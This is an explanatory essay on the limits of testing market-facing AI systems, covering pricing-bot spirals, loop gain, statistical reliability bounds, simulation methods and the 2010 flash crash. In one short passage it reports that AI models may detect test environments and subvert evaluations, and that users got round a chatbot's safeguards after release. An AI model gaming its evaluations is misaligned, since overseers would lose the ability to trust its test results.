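# Why testing cannot guarantee that AI systems acting in markets will not set off run-away feedback loops

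## Run-away feedback loops and what testing means

A market-facing AI system outputs orders, prices or transfers in a market where others react to them. Examples include programs that trade shares, set prices in an online shop, or move a customer's savings between accounts. Because others react, the system's actions partly determine the conditions in which it acts next. For example, it may sell shares, which lowers the price and leads other traders to sell, and their selling becomes its next input. These reactions usually die away, but in a run-away feedback loop each round of actions provokes another at least as large, until something outside the loop stops it.

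Firms test AI systems before using them, and the tests catch many faults. But a run-away feedback loop arises from several systems and people reacting to one another, and a tester can usually test only one of those systems. A system can therefore pass every test on its own and still take part in a crash, as ordinary trading programs did in the United States on 6 May 2010.

### The booksellers' loop

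One small, unusually well-documented case involved two programs and a biology book. In spring 2011, a researcher in the laboratory of Michael Eisen, an evolutionary biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, looked on Amazon for Peter Lawrence's out-of-print *The Making of a Fly*. Used copies started at $35.54. Two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, offered new copies for $1,730,045.91 and $2,198,177.95, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*.

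Eisen began following the page and worked out the two rules, which he set out in a blog post quoted in The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m* (2011). Once a day profnath's program set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later bordeebook's program set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's. A full round therefore multiplies the price by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684,

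which is growth of about 27% a day, enough to double the price in just under three days.

The recorded prices fit this closely. One round from bordeebook's $2,198,177.95 gives about $2,788,000, and Eisen found both copies near $2.8 million the next day. Digital Trends' *Why did Amazon charge $23,698,655.93 for a textbook?* misprints that figure as $28 million. A second round gives $3,536,675.16, and Eisen noted a price of $3,536,675.57 at the end of that day. Ten rounds from the same start give roughly $23,698,697, about $41 above the peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. Rounding in the published factors could easily explain the difference.

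At that rate, a copy priced at $134.97 would take about 51 rounds to reach the peak. If the two programs started at around that price, they had been raising each other's prices for about seven weeks before anyone at either business stepped in.

Somebody at profnath eventually stepped in. On 19 April its price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's program followed with $134.97, again 1.2706 times as much. The price then started climbing again. *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (Anderson, 2011) gives it as $237.19 on 23 April, although the old factors do not produce exactly that figure and one of the sellers may have adjusted something in between. By 26 April profnath had stopped competing.

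There were plausible reasons for both rules. Gregory (2011), writing from inside the antiquarian book trade in *The Genetics of Book Price Design*, traced them to the habits of sellers who know little about a book. Such a seller can look at what others ask and go slightly lower, to seem the bargain, or somewhat higher, to suggest a better copy. Eisen guessed more specifically that bordeebook may not have owned the book and meant to buy profnath's copy if an order came in, so it needed a margin over profnath's price.

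A careful seller might test each program against a fixed rival price of $100. Profnath's program sets its price at $99.83 and Bordeebook's at $127.06, and both prices stay there. At every rival price from $1 to $1,000, each program sets exactly the price its seller asked for. Neither program has a bug in the usual sense, and neither set of results shows the growth of 27% a day, because that growth comes only from multiplying the two programs' factors together.

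A test of one program could still have found something useful. Eisen complained that neither program had a "built-in sanity check", meaning a limit on the prices it could set. A tester who fed bordeebook's program a rival price of $10 million would have seen it return $12.7 million and might have added a cap. A cap of $500 would have limited the damage by ending the climb there, though the two prices would still have run up to it.

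### Loop gain

The loop gain, written g, is the size of one round of reactions divided by the size of the round before. In the booksellers' case, bordeebook's price rose by about $590,000 in one round and $748,000 in the next, so g was about 1.27, which is also the product of the two factors.

Take a more general market, where some outside event moves the price by an amount s. Traders react to the move, and their reactions move the price by a further gs. They react to that as well, which adds g²s, and so on. For g between 0 and 1 the total is

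s + gs + g²s + g³s + … = s / (1 − g).

When g is 0.5, the market ends up moving twice as far as the original shock. When g is 1, every round is as large as the last, so the total movement has no limit. When g is above 1, each round is larger than the last, and the loop continues until something stops it.

Amplification below the run-away point is common and does not require AI. In the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026), the committee that monitors threats to the whole UK financial system cited recent swings in South Korean share prices as evidence that leveraged exchange-traded funds can deepen a fall. A fund that promises twice the daily movement of an index holds $200 of shares for every $100 of its investors' money. After a 10% fall, the shares are worth $180 and the investors' stake is worth $80, so the fund should hold only $160 of shares and must sell $20 worth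 into a falling market. The committee judged that the effects on other markets had stayed limited, which is consistent with a gain below 1.

A trader's contribution to g has two parts: how much it sells when the price falls, and how far the price moves for each unit sold, which traders call price impact. Suppose an AI agent sells 2,000 shares for every 1% fall, and each 1,000 shares sold push the price down by 0.002%. A 1% fall then produces a reaction of 0.004%, and the agent adds 0.004 to g. Put many copies of it in the same market and let an outside event knock 1% off the price:

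| Agents | Loop gain g | Total fall after all reactions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 1.004% |
| 100 | 0.4 | 1.67% |
| 200 | 0.8 | 5% |
| 240 | 0.96 | 25% |
| 250 | 1 | no limit |

The first hundred agents make the fall worse by two-thirds of a percentage point. Going from 200 to 240 agents makes it worse by twenty points, and with ten more the fall has no limit. A developer who tests a single agent is looking for an extra 0.004 of a percentage point, which would be too small to distinguish from ordinary price movements. Even a trial with 50 agents would show little sign of danger, since g is 0.2 and the 1% shock becomes 1.25%. Extending that result in a straight line would predict a fall of 2.25% with 250 agents.

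A tester who knows the formula, however, does not have to extrapolate in a straight line. From a total fall of 1.67% with 100 agents, the tester can calculate that g = 0.4, or 0.004 per agent, which puts the danger point at 250 agents. In a market that followed the formula, careful small-scale tests would therefore be valuable.

Measurement error and changing market conditions both limit what these tests can establish. If a tester measures one agent's contribution to the feedback as 0.004, with an error of 0.001 either way, the total could reach the run-away threshold of 1 with anywhere from 200 to 333 agents. The more serious problem is that price impact depends on the market on a given day, not on the agent. When buyers withdraw, the same sale moves the price further. If price impact doubles, each agent adds 0.008, so 125 agents are enough for a run-away loop, and a population of 200 that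 totaled 0.8 on a quiet day now totals 1.6. The agents' program has not changed, so repeating the same tests on it would give the same results.

The formula is also a simplification that can err in either direction. Few traders react in strict proportion to a price move. Many do nothing until the price crosses some threshold and then sell heavily, so g can be close to zero for small shocks and above 1 for large ones. In such a market, people can learn almost nothing about large shocks from small ones. Other traders buy when prices fall, which lowers g. Real loops also end, because sellers run out of things to sell, exchanges halt trading, and share prices can't go below zero. Black Gate's *Why Amazon Lists Books For Over $20 Million* reprints Eisen's remark that "even more bizarre things" could happen with more than two sellers. The formula is useful for seeing how steeply the damage rises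 as g approaches 1, but not for forecasting a particular crash.

A gain below 1 can still do harm. Suppose two booksellers each undercut the other by 1%. Every round, the price falls to about 98% of what it was, so g is 0.98. Each drop is smaller than the last, but together they add up to the entire price. Gregory said this usually happens to used books under automatic pricing, with many ending at a penny and the seller making money from the shipping charge.

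### Kinds of test

People use the word "testing" for several different activities, and the booksellers' loop illustrates the differences. A test of one program feeds it chosen inputs and compares the outputs with what its designer wanted. Both pricing programs pass. A backtest tries a trading strategy on recorded past prices, which cannot react to it. A backtest of bordeebook's rule on last year's prices would have shown a steady 27% margin over the competition and no loop. An agent-based simulation is a computer model of a market in which many programmed traders affect one another through the price. It would have exposed this loop within a few simulated days if the modeller had included both rules, but neither seller had any particular reason to know the other's rule. A stress test examines how a system, a firm or a group of firms would fare in a chosen severe scenario, such as a rival tripling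 its price overnight. Whether it reveals a loop depends on whether it also covers how the rival reacts to the response. In a live trial, the system runs in the real market on a small scale while people watch. A trial with one book for one week would have exposed the booksellers' loop, because two programs were enough to cause it, but a trial with one trading agent out of a possible 250 would have shown nothing.

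The alternative to all of these is formal proof, which shows mathematically, from an exact description of the program and its surroundings, that a given outcome cannot occur. For the booksellers, the proof takes one line: if the two factors multiply to 1 or less, no round can leave the price higher than it was before. This covers every starting price and any number of days, which no trial can do, but it requires the rival's factor as a premise.

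British regulators already use or sponsor several of these methods for AI. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms behave, runs AI Live Testing and the Supercharged Sandbox. Its *AI in financial services* (2026) takes some of its examples of good and poor practice from these schemes. In April 2026 the Bank of England told parliament's Treasury Committee that it was examining AI risks through scenario analysis and simulations, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). It was responding to the committee's criticism that it was taking a wait-and-see approach.

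### What a strong guarantee demands

"We found no failure" is a statement about the conditions somebody tried. A strong guarantee must also cover conditions that nobody tried. It is a justified statement that, under stated assumptions, a failure cannot happen or its probability is below a stated, very small number. If the guarantee is probabilistic, there must be a reason to believe the number, and running without failure supports a very small number only after a very long time. Stating the assumptions lets other people check whether they hold.

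For AI systems that act in markets, the assumptions cause most of the difficulty. Suppose profnath had wanted to guarantee that its program would never take part in an upward price spiral. Without conditions, the claim is false, because any rival that automatically prices more than 0.17% above profnath sets off a spiral (1/0.9983 is about 1.0017). Testing cannot make it true, though tests against rivals that don't do this could make it look true for years. The claim becomes true and easy to prove if we assume that the rival always multiplies profnath's price by less than 1.0017. But that assumption is about a program that profnath did not write, could not inspect and could not change. The rival could also alter it the day after profnath had checked.

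The maker of one trading agent in the earlier example is in the same position. It can promise at most that its agent will not set off a run-away loop as long as there are fewer than 250 agents of that kind and price impact stays the same, and it controls neither condition.

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) sorted deployments of AI agents by how much common authority they are under: one organisation that governs every agent, several organisations under agreed rules, or an open environment with no governing authority. An exchange, where many firms trade under one rulebook, looks most like the middle case. They argued that in this case no single organisation can control the whole system, and failures can arise between agents where no single organisation's controls reach. They also listed evaluating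 many agents together among the remaining gaps in method.

Many systems don't need a strong guarantee against run-away feedback loops. For an online bookshop, a price cap and an occasional check of the listings are enough, because an absurd price on a book does little harm. Systems that trade government bonds or move deposits between banks need more assurance, because a loop there can harm people who never chose to deal with them.

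### How far such systems are in use

Programs that follow fixed trading rules have been common on exchanges for many years, but AI agents are newer. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) uses the term agentic AI for systems that can act on their own to reach specified goals, using tools and learning from feedback. The best recent figures on their use in British finance come from a survey by the Bank and the FCA, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, published on 26 October 2026.

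Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% used AI in some form. The questions about agents went to the 105 firms that completed the full survey. According to DIGIT's summary, *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 80% of these firms had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year. Firms used agents mostly for assistance, with 80% using them to support human decisions. Fewer had agents that carry out actions within predefined rules (46%) or that need human approval for certain actions (22%). Only 2% had agents with broad autonomy, which can start and complete actions with little human involvement at the time. Even counting plans for the coming year, no more than 9% expected to use agents for tasks such as executing trades or initiating payments.

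Jakubowski (2026), in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*, also described the use of AI in autonomous trading and execution as still limited. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide on trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on Financial Times reporting of 13 November. The survey relied on firms' own reports, and about a hundred answers cannot represent all of British finance, let alone hedge funds elsewhere. Still, nothing in these sources suggests that large numbers of autonomous AI agents are trading against one another in major markets today.

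The Financial Policy Committee took the same view at its meeting of 19 November 2026, saying that adoption of agentic AI in systemically important functions, those the whole financial system depends on, "continued to appear limited". In March it had found little evidence of adoption on a scale that would threaten the system, but it expected the risks to grow, perhaps quickly. Low use is reassuring for now, but it also means that live markets have so far produced little evidence of how large numbers of these agents behave together. In the worked example, the last few dozen agents caused nearly all the damage.

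The agents may react more alike than their numbers alone suggest. Outside suppliers provide 53% of the AI systems that firms in the survey rated most important, and 凤凰网 reported that only 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of such systems, while 81% relied mainly on the supplier's own assurances about safety. Firms that buy the same model may have agents that sell on the same signals. Traders call this crowding, meaning that many of them hold similar positions or follow similar rules and so act together. Crowding is the condition under which small contributions to g add up. This evidence is indirect, since two firms can use the same supplier's model in quite different ways.

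The committee considered the risk of "self-reinforcing interactions between agents", and warned that agents doing what their owners intended could still shift deposits or investments at the same moment, because they respond alike to the same information. That would drain liquidity, make prices swing more and leave firms and authorities less time to respond. The committee supported rigorous testing of AI models and continued monitoring of agents in use. According to DIGIT's summary of the October survey, only around half of the firms that completed it reported ongoing monitoring of their AI systems, and about as many reported periodic reviews. But the committee did not treat checks inside each firm as sufficient. "Individually intended actions could nevertheless produce destabilising collective outcomes", its record reads, and it called for an assessment of whether system-wide safeguards are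 adequate. Part of that work is under way in Project Logos. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reported that in this project the Bank and the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks, place AI agents in simulated markets as portfolio managers.

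## How much failure-free running proves about rare failures

A bank that has run a trading program for a year without trouble has some evidence that the program is safe. Engineers worked out how strongly such evidence supports safety for flight software, and later for self-driving cars. Failures in both can kill people but are so rare that a long test may never show one.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with the same probability p in every trial, and no trial affects another. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n clean trials a large p looks implausible, because a system that bad would probably have failed by then. By convention, testers set the limit at the value of p that would have made the clean run only 5% likely:

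(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

According to the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability after n trials without a failure is about 3/n. The bound is about 1% after 300 such trials and about 0.1% after 3,000.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees, gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver intervening, and concludes that its failure rate is "probably" below one in a million miles. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on that rate is three per million miles. A car that fails once per million miles on average still has a 37% chance of covering a million miles without a failure, so the confidence in "less than one in a million"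 is only about 63%. That may justify "probably", but a regulator who wanted 95% confidence would need three million miles without a failure.

The 95% is the chance that the test catches a car whose failure rate is exactly at the bound, not the chance that a car that passes is safer than that. If a hundred firms each submitted a car with a failure rate at the bound, about five would pass.

### Flight software

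Flight software has to meet a much harder target. Designers of life-critical systems aim for a chance of failure between one in ten million and one in a billion on a mission of one to ten hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for the strictest of these targets. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight runs for about ten billion hours between failures, so a tester with one copy would wait 1.14 million years, on average, to see it fail once. Running 10,000 copies side by side would cut the wait to 114 years, but these systems are so expensive that testers can rarely use more than ten.

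Butler and Finelli then considered possible shortcuts. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In one set of experimental data, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. To meet the flight target, it would have to fall to about 0.000000000000003. If the trend held, the programmer would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years of running.

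Another shortcut is to have separate teams write the same program and let the versions vote, so that the system fails only when at least two versions fail together. If the versions fail independently, this should almost never happen. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. When failures must be very rare, a failure-free test can't rule this out. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails about once in 100,000 hours, and independence would make joint failures rarer than once in a billion hours. If joint failures actually happened once in ten million hours, a hundred years of testing would most likely show none, and a tester who assumed independence would believe the system was hundreds of times safer than it was.

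They allowed an exception for systems that run slowly in use but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, showing the same one-in-a-billion reliability takes about 1.3 years. They set this case aside because flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second.

Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion in the same year by a different route. They used Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it as evidence comes in. For an observer who starts with almost no information, and then sees t₀ hours without failure, the chance of a further t hours without failure comes to roughly

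t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, this is one half, so a program that has run for t hours without failure has roughly even odds of running another t hours without failure. A program that has run for one year without failure has about a 50% chance of a second failure-free year and a 9% chance of ten more. To be 99% sure of the next year, its owner would need 99 failure-free years. These odds are rough, partly because it is difficult to write down a starting belief that represents total ignorance, as Littlewood and Strigini point out.

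An owner can also start with a more favourable belief, perhaps because the same team's earlier programs worked well. Suppose that belief counts as much as ten years of running without failure. The chance of no failure in the next year is then 10/11, or 91%, before any testing, and 11/12, or 92%, after a year of testing without failure, so nearly all the confidence comes from the starting belief. Littlewood and Strigini attributed the difficulty to a "paucity of evidence" and did not expect better statistics to overcome it.

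Some researchers are less pessimistic. Ashmore (2014) argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Strigini (2025) wrote that even when a formal argument shows one claim to be outlandish, a similar claim may be provable, usually after someone makes it more modest and finds real evidence. He also pointed out that scheduled air travel is remarkably safe. Software can therefore be extremely reliable even if nobody could prove it in advance.

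Regulators have found ways to work within this limit. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level, but also recognises that very high reliability is very difficult to show that way. In the early 1990s, certifiers of airliner software asked for good practice and documentation instead of a numerical failure rate. Under British nuclear guidelines of the time, engineers were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed greater reliability had to get it from separate safety mechanisms. Testers can demonstrate that failure rate, since by the rule of three it takes 30,000 failure-free demands. Littlewood and Strigini suggested more generally that the software's surroundings be arranged so that it does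 not need to be almost perfect.

### Self-driving cars

A large enough fleet of cars can provide evidence about rare failures just by driving. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, applied the same formula to US roads, where human drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A self-driving fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show at 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, by the safety researcher Koopman, uses the round figure of 300 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, because it would require observing about 96 deaths. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough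 to show that the fleet's injury rate was no higher than that of human drivers.

Ten years later, much of that evidence exists. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about 3 crashes instead of 58. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, a separate count from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, gives 64 crashes serious enough for a police report in about 50 million driverless miles. That is enough to estimate the rate of such crashes to within about 25% either way. The rate of deaths alone is harder to measure, because Waymo's total mileage has only just come close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock required of a fleet with no deaths at all.

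Waymo accumulated its miles by running many cars at once. It reported driving more than 4 million miles a week (Waymo, 2026), and at that rate it covers 275 million miles in about 16 months. Miles from different cars can be added together because a crash in Phoenix has almost no bearing on whether another car crashes in Atlanta. But the cars travel only on urban roads that the company has mapped beforehand (Quartz, 2026), so the total is evidence only about similar roads.

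### Thirty unchanged years

A limit of one market crash every ten years is loose by comparison. It is about one failure in 88,000 hours, which Butler and Finelli would have classed as moderate reliability. But it would still take 30 years of failure-free trading to rule out a crash rate that high at 95% confidence, using the rule of three (3 ÷ 0.1 = 30), and both the program and the market would have to stay the same throughout.

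| Failure-free years | 95% upper bound on the crash rate | Chance of a run this clean if the true rate is one crash a decade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 a year | 90% |
| 3 | 1 a year | 74% |
| 10 | 3 a decade | 37% |
| 30 | 1 a decade | 5% |

Even a system that will cause a crash every decade will therefore probably have a clean first year. Firms also change their programs. If a firm retrains its model every quarter, each version runs for only three months, and three months without a crash support an upper bound no lower than 12 crashes a year. The new version may closely resemble the old one, but to count the old version's record, the firm needs a separate argument that the changes did no harm. Littlewood and Strigini cited evidence that in some large systems with a long history of fixes, the next fix is as likely to make the software worse as better.

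A firm cannot multiply its evidence by running a hundred copies, as Waymo did. A hundred trading agents in the same market for a year do not supply a hundred years of evidence about market crashes, because they all see the same news and prices. If the year is calm, it is calm for all of them. Adding agents also changes the system being tested. In the earlier worked example, the loop gain was 0.4 with 100 agents and 0.96 with 240, so a clean record with 100 agents could not be carried over to 240.

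Counting orders instead of years raises the same problem. A program that sends 100,000 orders a day reaches three million in 30 trading days. If it does so without a failure, the rule of three seems to limit failures to one in a million orders. That limit is reasonable for a fault that affects single orders more or less at random, such as a rounding error. But a crash depends on the state of the whole market, and the program may have sent all three million orders during the same quiet period.

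### Markets that react to the system

The rule of three also assumes that p stays constant. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that their million miles might no longer be good evidence if human drivers got used to autonomous cars and began to drive more aggressively around them. In markets, people can make money by adapting. They copy a strategy that seems to work, trade ahead of one they have learned to predict, or stop dealing with a program that keeps beating them. A model whose forecasts move prices also changes the data it receives next. Butler and Finelli noted that testing is even harder when the failure probability varies with time, because the tester must estimate it separately for each period.

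Some participants look for weaknesses. Suppose a trading agent mishandles one pattern of orders in ten million. If patterns arrived at random, the agent might run for years before meeting the bad one. But a rival who discovers that pattern can send it every day, making the agent fail daily even though the agent itself has not changed. Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar example from chatbots. OpenAI and its testers evaluated ChatGPT over several months, and users got round its safety measures within a day of its release.

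AI models can also react to the test itself. Some have written during a test that they suspected they were being tested, and Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a system could detect features found only in the test environment and use them to subvert the evaluation. Such suspicion alone does not show that a model behaves differently in live use, but if a model does, any number of clean trials will show only how it behaves under test.

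### Too many mixtures

A run-away loop can need several participants, so a tester has to decide which ones to put together. Twenty trading strategies make 20 × 19 ÷ 2 = 190 pairs, which a firm could simulate in an afternoon. But any of the twenty may be present or absent, so there are 2²⁰, or about 1.05 million, possible mixes. If each strategy can be absent, small or large, there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion.

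At one second per mix, one computer would test the million mixes in 12 days and the 3.5 billion in 110 years. A thousand computers would need about 40 days for the larger number, so testing every mix of twenty strategies is possible but takes a lot of computing. Each additional strategy triples the work. Real markets have far more than twenty strategies, and firms keep their own secret.

Testing pairs would be enough if reactions simply added up, as in the formula for loop gain. Thresholds break this. Take a market that has just fallen by 1%, with three strategies:

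- A sells after a 1% fall and pushes the price down by another point.
- B sells after a 2% fall and pushes it down by another point.
- C sells after a 3% fall and pushes it down by ten points.

With A and B together, the fall stops at 3%. With A and C it stops at 2%, because C never starts selling, and with B and C it stays at 1%. All three pairs pass, but with A, B and C together the price falls by 13%. A tester who had also tried a starting fall of 2% would have found the problem with B and C alone. Varying the shock can therefore make up for some of the missing combinations, but it multiplies the number of tests again.

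### Searching for rare failures

Testers can search for failures in a simulator, whereas the discussion so far has assumed that they wait for failures to turn up by chance. A simulator can also run much faster than real time, which is the exception that Butler and Finelli allowed for slow systems. An agent that makes one decision a day might get through thousands of simulated days in an hour. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect adversarial testing, and simulations that randomly vary their conditions, to give stronger bounds than simply running the system.

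One such method, importance sampling, makes rare events common in the simulator and then corrects the estimate to account for this. Suppose a simulated market has six dealers who normally stand ready to buy. Each day, each dealer withdraws with probability 1/10, independently of the others, and the market crashes if all six withdraw. The chance of a crash on any given day is therefore (1/10)⁶, or one in a million. A plain simulation would need about 96 million days to estimate this chance to within 20%, because the tester needs to see about 96 crashes, the same as the number of deaths required in Kalra and Paddock's calculation.

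Now the tester raises each dealer's probability of withdrawing to 1/2. The market crashes on one day in 64, which is 15,625 times too often, so the tester counts each crash as 1/15,625 of a crash. In 6,400 simulated days, the market will crash about 100 times. Together, those crashes count as 0.0064 of a crash, and dividing by 6,400 days gives one in a million again. This estimate is as precise as the earlier one but takes 15,000 times fewer runs.

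This works only if the tester makes the right events more common. Suppose the failure of one large fund could also crash the same market, but the tester left that failure as rare as before. The 6,400 days would probably not include it, so the estimate would be too low even though it looked precise.

Adaptive stress testing requires less advance knowledge of where the danger lies. Engineers developed it for systems that keep aircraft from colliding. A search program controls the disturbances in a simulator, which in a market might be the timing of large sell orders or a delay in price data. Each run receives a score, which is higher the closer the market came to crashing and lower the more improbable the disturbances were. Over many runs, the search program learns which disturbances score well and finds some of the likelier routes to a crash. Developers can study these routes and fix the AI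 system being tested, which is often more useful than knowing the probability of a crash. But a search that finds no crashes does not by itself put an upper limit on that probability, because a better search might have found one.

These methods estimate probabilities for the simulator, which may differ from those in the real market. In the example, the dealers withdrew independently because the modeller wrote them that way. If a scare in the real market makes all six withdraw together on one day in a thousand, the true crash rate is about a thousand times the estimate, and further runs would only make the wrong estimate more precise. Assuming that dealers withdraw independently is the same mistake as assuming that separately written flight programs fail independently.

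A sensible tester would add scares of various sizes to the simulator, and even a rough guess at their frequency would have greatly improved the estimate here. Getting the frequency right requires records of real markets. A scare that happens on one trading day in a thousand would appear seven or eight times in thirty years of records, and for most of those years the market had no AI agents to react to it.

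## The crash of 6 May 2010: ordinary programs, an untested combination

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American shares lost hundreds of billions of dollars in value within minutes and regained it almost as fast, with no news to explain either movement. The programs involved were ordinary trading software of the time, not AI agents, and most of them seem to have done what their owners wanted. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, investigated the crash. They published their joint findings, part of the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, on 30 September 2010.

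### From 2:32 to 3:08

Share prices had been falling all day on worries about Greek government debt. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, the fund manager Waddell & Reed began selling 75,000 E-mini futures, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it already owned. An E-mini is a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies, at $50 per index point. The sale was the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position since the start of the year.

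The firm used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". If 20,000 contracts were traded in one minute, the program tried to sell 1,800 in the next.

At first, other traders absorbed the sales. Some were investors who wanted to hold the contracts, and others were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and resell within seconds. Arbitrageurs also bought the contracts. To profit from the gap in price, they sold either the matching shares or SPY, a fund that tracks the same index, at the same time. This spread the selling from the futures exchange in Chicago to the share markets.

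From 2:41 to the end of 2:44 the E-mini fell by about 3%. High-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier and, with few other buyers, began trading contracts back and forth among themselves. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all volume, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. The regulators called this a "hot-potato" effect. By 2:45:28 there were buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. By then Waddell & Reed's program had sold about 35,000 contracts.

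At that moment an automatic safeguard called Stop Logic paused E-mini trading for five seconds. It is triggered when a chain of stop orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a set level, would push the price more than six index points. During the pause, traders could enter and cancel orders but not trade. The market reopened slightly higher and rose more than 40 points in the next three minutes, according to a speech published by CME Group, which owns the exchange.

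Many individual shares collapsed after the futures had started to recover. Prices were moving so sharply that firms that normally stood ready to buy had paused their programs or withdrawn. Sell orders, many of them small investors' stop orders, therefore met almost no buyers. Some reached "stub quotes", bids as low as a penny that dealers post when they have to quote a price but don't want to trade. In *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) give the example of Accenture, a consulting firm whose shares traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices that differed by at least 60% from those at 2:40. By 3:08 the E-mini had nearly returned to its price before the drop.

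### The volume loop

The selling program used trading volume to measure how much the market could absorb. That is usually reasonable, since a busy market tends to have many buyers. But volume also includes trades in which one fast trader passes a contract to another without finding a lasting buyer. In the fourteen seconds before the pause, the fast traders traded 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Under the 9% rule, that trading allowed the program to sell another 2,430.

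Suppose that each contract the program sells changes hands h times within a minute, counting the first sale. It then adds h contracts to the volume, and the program sells 0.09 × h more in the next minute, so the loop gain is

g = 0.09h.

If buyers keep what they buy, h is 1 and g is 0.09, which has little effect. If each contract changes hands five times, g is 0.45, and the program sells about 1.8 times as fast as it would on other people's trading alone. The loop runs away once h passes 11. Nobody can determine h from the records, because E-mini contracts are interchangeable and cannot be traced individually. The gain on 6 May is therefore unknown, though it was probably higher when the fast traders were reselling to one another.

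High trading volume certainly made the program much faster. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) reports that an average of about 2.4 million contracts traded in each 405-minute session on the three previous days. At that rate, about 5,900 contracts a minute, the program would have needed two hours and twenty minutes. On 6 May it finished in about twenty minutes. Some of the extra volume came from the loop, but trading had been heavy all day, and frightened investors would have traded a lot anyway.

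### Each program on its own

A tester who ran the selling program on recorded volume from 3 to 5 May would have seen it sell 9% of that volume over a couple of hours, as its user had asked. Like any backtest, this one could not have shown the feedback loop. A more cautious tester could have multiplied the volume by ten, cut the price by 5% and seen the program sell faster as the price fell. This would have taken little effort and no knowledge of anyone else's software, and the result might have persuaded the firm to add a price limit.

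Waddell & Reed had used a more careful method in an earlier sale, which the regulators compared with the one on 6 May. In the earlier sale, the firm combined selling by hand with several programs that took account of price and time as well as volume. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, an average of at most 250 a minute, compared with about 3,750 a minute on 6 May. This was good evidence that the market could absorb 75,000 contracts from one seller, but it was little guide to the effect of selling them at least fifteen times as fast in a market already short of buyers.

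The other programs would also have passed testing. A high-frequency program should keep its holdings small, so that its owner does not lose much if prices move. An arbitrage program should buy where the price is lower and sell where it is higher. A share-trading program should stop when prices look wrong. When these programs ran together, the high-frequency programs soon had to sell to keep their holdings small, the arbitrage programs spread the selling to shares, and the share-trading programs stopped just as the selling arrived.

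### The dispute over causes

The regulators took some time to settle on this account. In their preliminary findings of May 2010, they said the 5% fall in the futures might have been a result of the turmoil rather than its trigger, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*.

CME Group (2010) objected to the final account the day after it appeared, arguing that the 75,000 contracts made up only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume. It added that the firm accounted for less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, and sold more than half of its contracts while the market was rising. The exchange had an interest in defending its own market, but these figures are compatible with the regulators'. A program that had sold 35,000 contracts by the low still had 40,000, more than half, left to sell. Its share could also drop below 9% because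 it worked from the previous minute's volume. If volume doubles from one minute to the next, 9% of the old volume is only 4.5% of the new.

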